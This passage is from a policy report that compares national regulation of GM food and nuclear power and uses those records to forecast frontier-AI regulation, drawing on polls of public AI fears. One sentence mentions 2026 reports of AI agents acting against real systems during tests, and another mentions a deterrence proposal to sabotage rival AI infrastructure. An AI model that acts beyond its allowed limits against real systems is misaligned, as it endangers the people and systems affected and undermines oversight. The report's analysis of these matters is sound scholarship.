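The 1999 Eurobarometer asked 16,082 people in the fifteen countries then in the EU whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell found three common patterns in the answers. Supporters thought an application useful, safe and acceptable. Risk-tolerant supporters saw a risk but accepted it, and opponents rejected the application on every count.

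Opponents of GM food rose from 20 percent of all respondents in 1996 to 24 percent in 1999. Among people who fitted one of these patterns, the opponents' share rose from 39 to 53 percent, but more than half of the 1999 sample fitted none of the patterns or left a question unanswered. Much of the change came from people who had been in favor in 1996 and no longer held a clear view. The immediate shock of the BSE announcement cannot account for the rise, because the 1996 survey took place some months after it.

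How officials interpreted such figures depended on why people opposed GM food. Many experts thought its benefits were obvious, so they concluded that the public was exaggerating the risks and that clearer information would help. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, tested this explanation using two other statements from the same survey, that GM food would benefit many people and that it posed no risk to future generations. They excluded anyone neutral or undecided, leaving a sample of 4,524.

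| Group | Sees benefit | Sees risk | Share of sample | Would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relaxed** | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| **Trade-off** | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| **Uninterested** | No | No | 6% | 27% |
| **Skeptical** | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |

Among people who saw no benefit, support was 27 percent for those who saw no risk and 17 percent for those who saw one. Among people who saw a risk, support was 35 points higher for those who also saw a benefit. In a regression by Gaskell and colleagues, perceived risk affected support more when people perceived greater benefits, even after controlling for trust, education, gender, knowledge of biology and optimism about technology. They interpret this to mean that people first ask what a product is for, and don't weigh its risks if they find no answer. Crops that resist weedkiller save farmers money but give shoppers no benefit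 they can notice.

Calming people's fears would therefore have done little to win over the largest group. The study's evidence on cause and effect is weaker. Someone who already dislikes GM food may deny its benefits for that reason, and the survey cannot distinguish this from a considered judgment that the food is pointless. In response, Gaskell and colleagues point to mobile phones, which spread quickly despite alarming reports about brain damage because people found them useful. They also acknowledge that the three main groups might give different weights to risk and benefit.

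Trust in government, industry and shops still mattered. Each extra point on a three-point measure of that trust raised the odds that a person was relaxed about GM food, rather than seeing a trade-off, by about 50 percent.

In the same survey, 69 percent of Americans but only 46 percent of Europeans called GM food useful. This difference itself needs explaining, because the crops offered American shoppers no more than they offered European ones. Gaskell and colleagues do not say why Americans saw a benefit.

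### Accepting the medicine and refusing the food

Europeans were not hostile to genetic engineering in general. Among people with a settled view in 1999, only 13 percent opposed medicines made with modified bacteria, such as insulin, and 8 percent opposed genetic testing. GM crops had more opponents, at 34 percent, but still fewer than GM food. Gaskell suspects that food scares had made people especially careful about what they ate.

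The attitudes that supposedly drive opposition to GM food were also common among its supporters. Half of supporters agreed that it threatened the natural order, and 31 percent said they dreaded the idea. Unease about interfering with nature may be necessary for opposition, but it is not sufficient. By 2010, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, 53 percent of Europeans expected biotechnology to improve life over the next twenty years and 20 percent expected it to make life worse.

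This selectiveness is evidence against a general European fear of technology. Polls in the late 1990s found roughly the reverse pattern among Americans, who were comfortable with GM crops but uneasy about some medical uses of biotechnology, especially embryonic stem cells.

### Japan and China

Japan's response to GM crops was closer to Europe's than to that of the United States. In the surveys compared in *Japanese Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food*, Japanese and French respondents resisted weedkiller-tolerant, pest-resistant and nutrient-enriched crops more strongly than British and American ones did. Japan made GM labels compulsory in April 2001, five months before it found its first case of mad cow disease, so the disease at home can't have been the reason. Japan still imports large amounts of GM maize and soy, although its own farmers grow no GM food crops commercially.

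China's record looks more like industrial policy. The country planted GM cotton from 1997 but held back GM staple foods, and insect-resistant rice that passed its safety review in 2009 was never grown commercially. In 2012 Chinese families learned that researchers had fed GM rice to their children without properly telling them, which increased public suspicion. By 2013 President Xi Jinping had called for bold research, cautious commercial use and a domestic market that foreign companies did not dominate. At the end of 2023 the government licensed 26 seed companies to sell GM maize and soybeans.

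### Gene editing as a test

Newer methods can change a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM law also covered plants made this way. The law regulated plants by how they were made, so an approach from 1990 applied to methods that did not exist at the time.

On 17 June 2026 the EU loosened its rules for many of these plants. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They are exempt from the GM rules, although their seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the plants. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, approval and labels, and national governments may ban their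 cultivation. According to the European Commission, the rules will apply from 17 July 2028.

Parliament also insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or make insecticide, the two main traits of the first GM crops, could not enter category 1. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) instead gives examples such as low-gluten wheat, whose benefit a shopper can see. The politicians who promoted the law seem to have understood Gaskell's point.

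The governments' vote was close. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, reports that the 18 of 27 states that voted in favor represented 66.59 percent of the EU's population, and the law needed 65 percent. Minutes of the Council of the European Union list Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia as opposed, with Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstaining. In the Council's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on plants* (2026), Austria complained that category 1 plants would reach the market with no risk assessment and no label for shoppers. Opponents made much the same arguments in the 1990s.

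Austria's consistency was unusual. In 1999, opponents made up at least 59 percent of people with a settled view in six countries: Sweden, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, Austria and Greece. All of them except Austria voted for the new law. Italy did too, so all five governments that had announced the 1999 blockade voted for it.

Governments may act without public support. France voted for the gene-editing law even though French consumers had been much less accepting of such changes than Americans. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* reports that Lusk and Anne Rozan found 77 percent of Americans but only 38 percent of the French accepted moving a gene within the same plant species. The vote also does not imply support for older GM crops, which remain under the old rules.

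Rules differ within the United Kingdom, although all four nations lived through the same beef scandal. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) describes the EU's category 1 as similar to the rules England adopted for "precision bred" plants under a 2023 act. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland still do not let farmers grow these plants.

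## What do these records predict for the regulation of frontier AI?

The records on reactors and crops point in opposite directions for Japan. Its return to nuclear power after Fukushima suggests it will be relaxed about advanced AI, but its consumers resist GM crops about as firmly as the French do, which suggests it will be wary. Because anyone can pick the precedent that fits once the outcome is known, an explanation of past regulation deserves credit only if it yields a prediction about frontier AI that could turn out false. The prediction has to name a country. It also has to concern either that country's receptiveness to the catastrophic framing or the strictness of its regulation, because most of the explanations address only one of these.

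### A ranking from Hofstede's scores

Uncertainty avoidance is the easiest explanation to turn into a prediction, because Hofstede gave each country a score. Countries with high scores are supposed to want firm rules, so a higher score should mean a more demanding AI law. The scores don't support a definite prediction about receptiveness.

The scores in Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015) give this order:

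| Predicted rank for strictness | Country | Uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japan | 92 |
| 2 | South Korea | 85 |
| 3 | Germany | 65 |
| 4 | United States | 46 |
| 5 | Britain | 35 |
| 6 | China | 30 |

Germany makes its AI law jointly with other EU members, and the EU has no score of its own. The EU's five largest members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) hold about two-thirds of its population, and their population-weighted average score is about 79. Germany stays third whether we use its own score or this average, because both lie between South Korea's 85 and the United States' 46.

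The ranking of six countries predicts which will be stricter in each of the 15 possible pairs. A random ordering would get 7.5 pairs right on average, 12 or more right about 7 percent of the time, and 13 or more right about 3 percent of the time. Thirteen correct pairs is therefore a reasonable standard for calling the prediction a success.

The bottom of the ranking is uncertain. Only five points separate Britain from China, and Boyd's *Geert Hofstede™ Cultural Dimensions* marks China's score with an asterisk, the usual sign for an estimate, because the original IBM surveys did not cover the country. A bigger problem is that the GLOBE project, a later survey of managers in about 60 societies, measured uncertainty avoidance with different questions and got a different ranking. Its scores for how societies currently behave put Germany first among these six countries and Japan and South Korea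 last. If Japan and South Korea turn out to regulate most strictly, that would support Hofstede's version of the trait over GLOBE's, but it would be odd to credit uncertainty avoidance in general for the result.

### What evidence would move each country

Jasanoff's theory of civic epistemology predicts which warnings officials will believe. In her account, Americans trust claims tested in open contest, the British trust individuals with a proven record, and Germans trust representative bodies.

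Climate change is a useful precedent for AI because scientists also warned of a future global disaster that they inferred partly from models. Jasanoff (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, compares how the three countries responded to the warning. In August 1986 the cover of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* showed Cologne Cathedral half under the North Sea, with the headline *Klimakatastrophe* (climate catastrophe). The next year parliament set up an inquiry commission of scientists and politicians. In 1990 the commission endorsed the theory of human-caused warming and proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 30 percent by 2005, which the cabinet lowered to 25 percent. Hardly anyone in Germany disputed the science. In the United States, industry-funded dissent found allies in Congress and the White House, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ordered the EPA to explain why it was not regulating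 greenhouse gases. In Britain that year, a judge checked Al Gore's climate film claim by claim, found nine errors, and let schools show it with guidance notes.

If the pattern holds for AI, American officials will keep arguing about catastrophic risk even when most experts agree, because any interested party can bring its own expert. British officials will respond when people they trust can demonstrate a dangerous ability in an actual model. German officials will respond when a body that includes industry, unions and scientists endorses the warning, and there should be little argument afterward. Jasanoff's account would be weakened if Britain acted on forecasts alone, or if Germany began treating AI as a catastrophic risk because a few famous researchers said so.

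In Germany, the magazine cover came before the commission, which may only have ratified an alarm that Chernobyl had prepared. Jasanoff also suggests that memories of bombed cities made it easy for Germans to imagine the ruin of a civilization. That would predict early German alarm about AI even without a commission, which differs from the forecast about representative bodies.

The comparison leaves out East Asia. For South Korea, the nearest substitute is the idea of "atoms for development", in which officials saw reactors as a means to national wealth and strength. If they see AI the same way, they will probably be slow to respond to warnings of catastrophe and reluctant to burden their own industry.

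### Institutions and interests

Institutional explanations predict the form of regulation better than its severity. If Kagan is right about American habits, companies and activists will fight over American AI rules in court, and the strictness of those rules will depend on the outcome. Institutional explanations also predict that British officials will prefer private negotiation to binding rules.

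Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, made similar predictions for three powers. They expected the EU to treat AI as a product that needs certification, the United States to treat it as a risk for each sector to manage, and China to treat it as a matter of social stability. To test this, they measured which words appear near "safety" more often than chance in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers mean different things by "safety", so agreement on "AI safety" can hide disagreement about what they are regulating.

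The evidence is much better for the EU than for the other two. The program apparently moved a 15-word window through the text one word at a time, so a word that occurs once is counted in 15 windows. "Health" appears in 975 windows, which is about 65 occurrences, and "stability" in 135, which is about nine. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15, so the main American result may rest on one sentence.

A simpler forecast, based on economic interests, is that governments whose companies lead in frontier AI would regulate lightly and governments without such companies would regulate strictly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest developers, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. The EU, Japan and South Korea would therefore be stricter than the United States and China. Britain is harder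 to place because Google DeepMind is based there but owned by an American company.

The explanation based on interests is hard to test because nearly every government hopes to have a leading AI company one day, and defenders of the explanation could attribute any lenient law to that hope. The test must therefore classify countries by the models their companies had actually made when the law passed. Interests and Hofstede's scores make the same prediction for the United States and China, so light rules there could not decide between the two explanations. They disagree about Britain, which should be more lenient than the United States according to Hofstede's scores and stricter according to interests.

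### Selective precaution and accidents

If precaution is selective, as the random sample of 100 risks suggested, no country will be strictest on AI in general. One might regulate hiring software most strictly and another weapons-related abilities. To test this, researchers could fix a list of about ten AI risks in advance. The prediction fails if the same jurisdiction is strictest on nearly all of them. Selective precaution also implies that a country's record on regulating reactors doesn't help predict its AI policy.

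If trigger events drive regulation, rules should tighten first where AI has done visible harm, probably within a couple of years. Protests against GM crops give a reason for doubt. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what campaigners for a pause in AI development can learn from those protests, judges with only 50 to 60 percent confidence that the crops never produced a clear "warning shot". Yet the protesters won a de facto European moratorium. Defenders of the trigger explanation can answer that mad cow disease was the trigger. But nearly every country has had a recent scandal in some other field, so if those count, the prediction can hardly fail. A useful test would count only harm caused by AI.

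| Explanation | Country or region | Expected receptiveness to the catastrophic framing | Expected strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General risk culture, judged by reactors** | Germany | High and early | High |
| | Japan | Low | Low |
| **Uncertainty avoidance** | Japan, South Korea | No prediction | Highest |
| | Germany and the EU | No prediction | Middle |
| | United States, Britain, China | No prediction | Lowest, in that order |
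| **Civic epistemology** | United States | Disputed even when most experts agree | No prediction |
| | Britain | High after trusted experts demonstrate a danger | No prediction |
| | Germany | High after a representative body endorses the warning | No prediction |
| **Technology as national development** | South Korea | Low | Low |
| **Institutions** | United States | No prediction | Uneven and dependent on lawsuits |
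| | Britain | No prediction | Few binding rules |
| | EU | Warnings recast as product safety | Detailed checks before sale |
| | China | Warnings recast as threats to social order | High for what systems publish |
| **Economic interests** | United States, China | No prediction | Low |
| | EU, Japan, South Korea | No prediction | High |
| | Britain | No prediction | In between |
| **Selective precaution** | All | Unrelated to earlier hazards | No overall ranking |
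| **Trigger events** | Wherever AI does visible harm | Rises after the incident | Rises within about two years |

A country is a crude unit for these predictions. In *AI Stakeholder Imaginaries*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng compare how companies, governments, academics, journalists and civil society describe the future of AI in the United States, China and Germany, and argue against treating national perceptions as uniform.

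### Scholars who use the precedents, and their critics

Scholars who apply these precedents to AI mostly ask what governments should do rather than what they will do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Many concern weapons and diplomacy. Some, for example, propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI infrastructure. Only a newer group deals with safety rules inside one country.

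Critics of the nuclear analogy object that a bomb has one purpose while AI has thousands, that inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, that private firms lead in AI, and that people don't agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. The failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, is still a warning against offers that would lock in one country's lead. This is a good defense of the analogy as a source of ideas but a weaker one of forecasts, because the prediction that a country will treat AI as it treated reactors depends on the two being alike in whatever caused the earlier behavior.

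Civilian nuclear power is a closer match to frontier AI than nuclear weapons are. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, because an accident could cost more than ordinary compensation can cover. American law has capped the industry's liability since 1957. The cap shows that a government eager to have an industry can take on part of its catastrophic risk. Counting safety rules would miss this form of leniency.

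Fewer scholars have compared AI with genetically modified crops. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, which calls itself a precautionary tale for AI governance, opens with a passage that could be about either technology. The paper describes a long-awaited, mostly American technology that elites consider safe but a few commentators think could cause planet-wide catastrophe. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* looks for lessons in the governance of genome editing, including its use in farming.

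### Where frontier AI differs

Germany could close its own reactors, but most governments have no frontier AI developer to restrain. They can only set the terms on which foreign models enter their market, and a developer can choose to stay out. A government might therefore pass a weak law despite public worry, because it fears losing access to the models. The concentration of frontier developers in a few countries weakens every prediction of regulatory strictness based on national culture, including those from Hofstede's ranking.

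GM crops had no military value, and governments took care to present reactors as separate from bombs, but armies and offices can use the same general-purpose AI model. This military value weakens the institutional predictions and Jasanoff's, because courts usually defer to governments on national security and secret evidence cannot persuade a public that expects to test it. It also gives the United States and China a reason for light rules other than company profits.

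The German anti-nuclear movement is a poor guide to how Germans will organize against AI, which undercuts the forecast of high and early German alarm. Winegrowers at Wyhl could organize against a reactor planned near them, but catastrophic AI risk has no comparable location. Data centers do have neighbors, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation* stresses how large and visible the infrastructure is, but those neighbors mostly complain about electricity, water and noise. Campaigns against GM crops had no single contested site, but they could target supermarkets. Chatbot users, unlike shoppers offered GM food, get a benefit they can notice, so a European consumer revolt seems less likely than it was with GM food.

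Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, released four years earlier. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in how fast it spreads, and calls for governance at "software speed". Fast change especially weakens predictions based on Hofstede's ranking. The German Constitutional Court refused to demand fixed limits for reactors because science would overtake them, and the same reasoning could lead even a country that favours strict rules to write a short, general AI law. Fast change also weakens the trigger prediction, since the model that caused an accident may be obsolete before a law passes.

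The harms of AI also cross borders, because anyone with an internet connection may be able to use a model made elsewhere. An incident in one country could therefore alarm people everywhere, which would contradict the prediction that rules follow accidents close to home. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders too, though, and it increased protest in West Germany but not in France. Strict national rules would also protect people less, so an alarmed government might work on a treaty instead of a statute.

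## Do people in different countries fear different AI risks?

Several of these predictions assume that each nation's public has its own fears about technology and that officials act on them. Surveys can show whether these fears differ. Researchers have asked people in many countries how they feel about AI and how they want it governed, but few have asked about catastrophe.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

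Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In every country, the average answer leaned toward agreement that AI requires regulation, from 4.8 out of 7 in India to 5.6 in China.

Agreeing with such a question requires no trade-off, so Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety against AI harms or to promote innovation. Governments or technology firms wrote it, and its rules were national or international. A computer set these features at random, so if people chose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must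 have influenced their choices.

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation 44 percent, a gap of about 12 points. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time. The gaps between options for who should write the rules, and at what level, were only about 3 points each.

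| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 |

*Gaps in percentage points. A negative number means that people preferred the opposite.*

Germans and Britons have almost the same preference for safety, and Americans are only about 4 points behind the Germans. The Indian and Chinese gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. Hofstede's scores, which predicted stricter laws in the United States than in Britain, do not predict this ranking well either, since Britons had the strongest preference for safety.

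Inattentive answers may explain part of the Indian result. Lundgren and Tallberg included a trick question to catch careless readers, and 53 percent of Indian respondents failed it. Random answers shrink every measured difference toward zero. But only 31 percent of Chinese respondents failed, so inattention is a poor explanation for the Chinese result. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries care more about economic growth. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to call AI an opportunity, and in the sample as a whole, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Left-wing and right-wing respondents barely differed.

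Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, and they had by far the clearest preference for government over companies. Their level of agreement may be inflated, since they rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they use rating scales differently. Their preference for government does not have this problem because it comes from forced choices. It also suggests that wanting state control is not necessarily a sign of fear.

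### What the polls say about catastrophe

None of the nine choices concerned extinction or AI that escapes human control. The closest was warfare, which Lundgren and Tallberg introduced with examples such as attack drones that can operate with little or no human oversight. The preference for safety was 14 points for warfare, compared with 12 for both the workplace and policing. People could also interpret "safety against AI harms" differently, as anything from keeping a job to preventing a massacre. The experiment therefore measures how much people want protective rules, which is closer to strictness than to receptiveness to the catastrophic framing.

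Some polls do include questions about loss of control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about it, and that the share has held steady. One of its sources is a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. The paper does not give separate figures for each country, so the 60 percent cannot be used to tell whether Germans worry more than Americans.

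The concern does not seem strong. Respondents in the same five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research in which both experts and the public thought an AI catastrophe unlikely. People can reasonably worry about something unlikely, as the German Ethics Commission did about reactors, but those who worry this way may never press a politician about it.

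Polls about AI in general show larger national differences, though not always the expected ones. In a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center in spring 2025, half of Americans but only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, even though South Korea has one of the highest uncertainty avoidance scores of the countries compared here. Americans also seem more worried than Europeans about work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 percent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and a European survey in which more than 60 percent took a positive view of AI and robots in the workplace. The two polls used different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the results don't fit the view that Europeans are more cautious.

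### Does uncertainty avoidance predict worry about AI?

Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI*, tested Hofstede's measure by combining his scores for ten European countries with 7,855 people's answers to a Eurobarometer survey from November 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Respondents picked the problems they feared AI could cause from a list. Half chose situations where it is unclear who is responsible, such as an accident involving a self-driving car, 44 percent chose discrimination, and 39 percent chose situations where there is nobody to complain to. The problems that Wilczek and colleagues analyzed did not include catastrophe.

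People in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance scores were more likely to fear unclear responsibility and having nobody to complain to, but no more likely to fear discrimination. This fits the idea that uncertainty avoidance is a dislike of ambiguity, since the first two fears are about not knowing whom to hold to account.

In the raw data, people in high-scoring countries were slightly less likely to say that AI ethics needs public intervention. This link disappeared once Wilczek and colleagues controlled for age, education, politics and other differences, but people in high-scoring countries were still more likely to trust the industry to deal with ethical issues itself. Wilczek and colleagues put more weight on an indirect link, in which people in high-scoring countries were more likely to fear having nobody to complain to, and people with that fear were more likely to support government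 rules.

All of these estimates are weaker than a sample of 7,855 suggests, because the sample contains only ten national scores. Wilczek and colleagues also controlled for each country's type of media system, which sorted the ten countries into five pairs. The effect of uncertainty avoidance could therefore show up only in differences within a pair, such as between Poland and the Czech Republic. Britain and Ireland have identical scores, so the finding about culture depends on the other four pairs, each made up of neighboring countries.

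### Germans and Chinese on 71 possible futures

*AI Perceptions Across Cultures* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of fears. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. They rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, and the results are given on a scale from −100 to +100.

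| Average over all statements | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | 18 | 4 |
| **Usefulness** | 7 | 22 |
| **Overall value** | −12 | 20 |

The German participants saw AI as riskier and less useful than the Chinese participants did, but they did not expect catastrophe. They rated the likelihood of "AI will destroy humanity" at −54, their second-lowest rating, after the statement that AI will decide on matters of life and death. The destruction of humanity was not among the Chinese participants' three least likely statements, so they must have rated it at least 16 points higher. If the two populations differ in the same way, Germans would be more pessimistic about AI but less inclined to expect its most extreme danger.

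The samples are too small to show that people in Germany and China fear different AI risks. Brauner and colleagues recruited 52 people in Germany and 60 in China through their own social networks, and half of the Germans were 25 or younger. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about a dozen people per country rated any one statement. Some answers are hard to interpret, such as the German participants' judgment that it would be very risky for AI to increase social justice. The averages over all 71 statements are more reliable than the rating of any single statement.

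The study also found that risk and usefulness mattered about equally in the overall value Chinese participants gave a statement, while usefulness counted roughly twice as much as risk for Germans. Gaskell and colleagues found something similar in European attitudes to GM food, where people who saw no benefit mostly opposed it whatever they thought of the danger. German reserve about AI may therefore come partly from doubt about its usefulness.

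Brauner and colleagues mention another study, in which Chinese respondents accepted AI more readily than Germans but did not differ clearly from them in how much they feared it. They also mention a comparison of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was the main reaction in the United States, Canada and Australia, while excitement was the main reaction in India, Brazil and Nigeria. South Koreans stood out for calling AI useful. These results suggest that enthusiasm for AI varies between countries more than fear does.

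### Which risks the news stresses

Most people have no direct experience of dangerous AI, so what they fear may depend on what they read. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language news about AI from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described negative effects and sort those effects into categories.

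| Risk category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The order of priorities was much the same everywhere. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America. This gap of about two percentage points is much smaller than the gap between existential and societal risk, which was more than 40 points in both Europe and North America.

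The regional figures from Allaham and colleagues cover only English-language journalism, so they leave out the news that Germans, Japanese or Chinese read in their own languages, and the European figure probably reflects Britain more than the continent. The researchers could use only articles that were not behind paywalls. GPT-4o also put about 15 percent of a checked sample into a plainly wrong category. The existential category is narrower than catastrophic risk, because the study counted articles about AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons under content safety.

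*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, compares individual countries using 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Here the differences were larger. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 45 percent of South African articles but 25 percent of Israeli ones. Socioeconomic harm appeared in 37 percent of both British and American articles, and discrimination appeared in 21 and 20 percent. The two countries differed more on malicious use of AI, which appeared in 38 percent of British articles and 31 percent of American ones.

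This second study groups extinction under failures and limits of AI systems, together with ordinary faults such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. American outlets covered that category more than British ones did, but the figure doesn't show how much of the coverage concerned catastrophe.

Differences within the United States were sometimes as large as those between countries. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-wing American outlets and 25 percent of those from left-wing ones. That gap is slightly wider than the one between Israel, which had the most such coverage, and India, which had the least. On this topic, right-wing outlets complained of bias against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color. In coverage of system failures, Allaham and colleagues found right-wing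 outlets writing about the end of humankind and left-wing outlets writing about unreliable chatbots.

Neither study covers news published after October 2024. Later events, such as the 2026 reports of AI agents acting against real systems during tests, could have changed which risks the news emphasizes.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Hearing about existential AI risk does not seem to make people in Britain and the United States worry less about current harms, as it might if their attention were limited. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people, described in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release published by AlphaGalileo. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present threats or benefits. Whatever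 they had read, participants remained much more worried about bias, disinformation and lost jobs than about the end of humanity.

Reading a few headlines once is weaker exposure than the years of speeches and news coverage about extinction that critics fear. But existential risk took up only about 7 percent of the articles in the 27-country study, so it could have crowded out little other coverage.

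A different question is which warnings make people act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Over 15 rounds, each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. This forced them to rank messages they might otherwise all have called important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and even among 18- to 24-year-olds they came fourth of the six themes.

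Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to three habits of mind. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond most to things that could happen to them personally. The test did not measure these habits, so the explanation is a guess, but the third habit fits the history of Wyhl, where winegrowers first worried about their grapes. Internet search trends also fit it. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent public warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. This gives some support to the view that trigger events drive demand for rules, and here the trigger was a present harm.

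The test is weaker evidence against the catastrophic framing as a whole. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also describe a catastrophe, had modest success and did better than those about extinction. They appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A low rank means only that other messages moved people more. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for AI regulation, so they were looking for the most useful slogan rather than the most widespread fear. Everyone they tested was American, so the results don't show whether extinction would also come last in Germany or Japan.

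### Do publics differ as much as policies?

People in the Western countries fear similar AI risks. Germans and Britons prefer safety to innovation by almost the same margin, yet EU law, which applies in Germany, puts binding duties on the developers of the largest models, and Britain has no such law. Americans are slightly less concerned with safety than either. But Lundgren and Tallberg calculate that the least popular policy package in their experiment combined innovation, industry authority and national rules, and they consider it close to current American policy. If public opinion determined the law, the three countries should have similar laws.

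China is the exception, because its public differs from the others. Its respondents' support for government control and national rules resembles what their government does, but public opinion there may follow policy rather than shape it. Brauner and colleagues point out that the Chinese state controls the media, which may portray AI favorably. Similarly, shoppers in the United States were calm about GM food partly because the government had not required a label.

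The difference in Western policies could instead come from elites, meaning the officials, politicians, experts and executives who shape the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg offer a partial test by comparing 1,632 respondents with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The high-status group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, twice the difference between Germans and Americans. Its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

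Some of that class difference may reflect differences between countries, because Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries for this comparison. About 48 percent of their Indian respondents and 35 percent of their Chinese ones counted as high-income, against roughly 13 percent in Germany, Britain and the United States. The high-status group therefore probably includes many people from the two countries with the weakest preference for safety, and Chinese respondents at every status level tend to strongly favor government. High-status respondents are also an imperfect substitute for the people who write AI laws, whom none of these studies surveyed.

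The argument that elites explain the differences in regulation is therefore mostly a process of elimination. Western publics have similar views of AI risk, and British and American newspapers stress similar risks, but the laws differ. AI ranks low among the problems that voters name, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public pays little attention to. On that view, a small group of officials and advisers who took catastrophic risk seriously could change a government's policy without changing many voters' minds, and another government could ignore the same warnings with little political backlash.

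## How did catastrophic AI risk enter policy in Britain and the United States?

Britain in 2023 is the clearest case of a small group changing a government's policy while most voters were focused on other issues. That March, the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and gave them five general principles to apply. By November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded a public institute to test the most capable models. The US government moved in the same direction over the same months, reversed course in January 2025, and returned to the subject after two alarming events in 2026.

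### Who carried the warning

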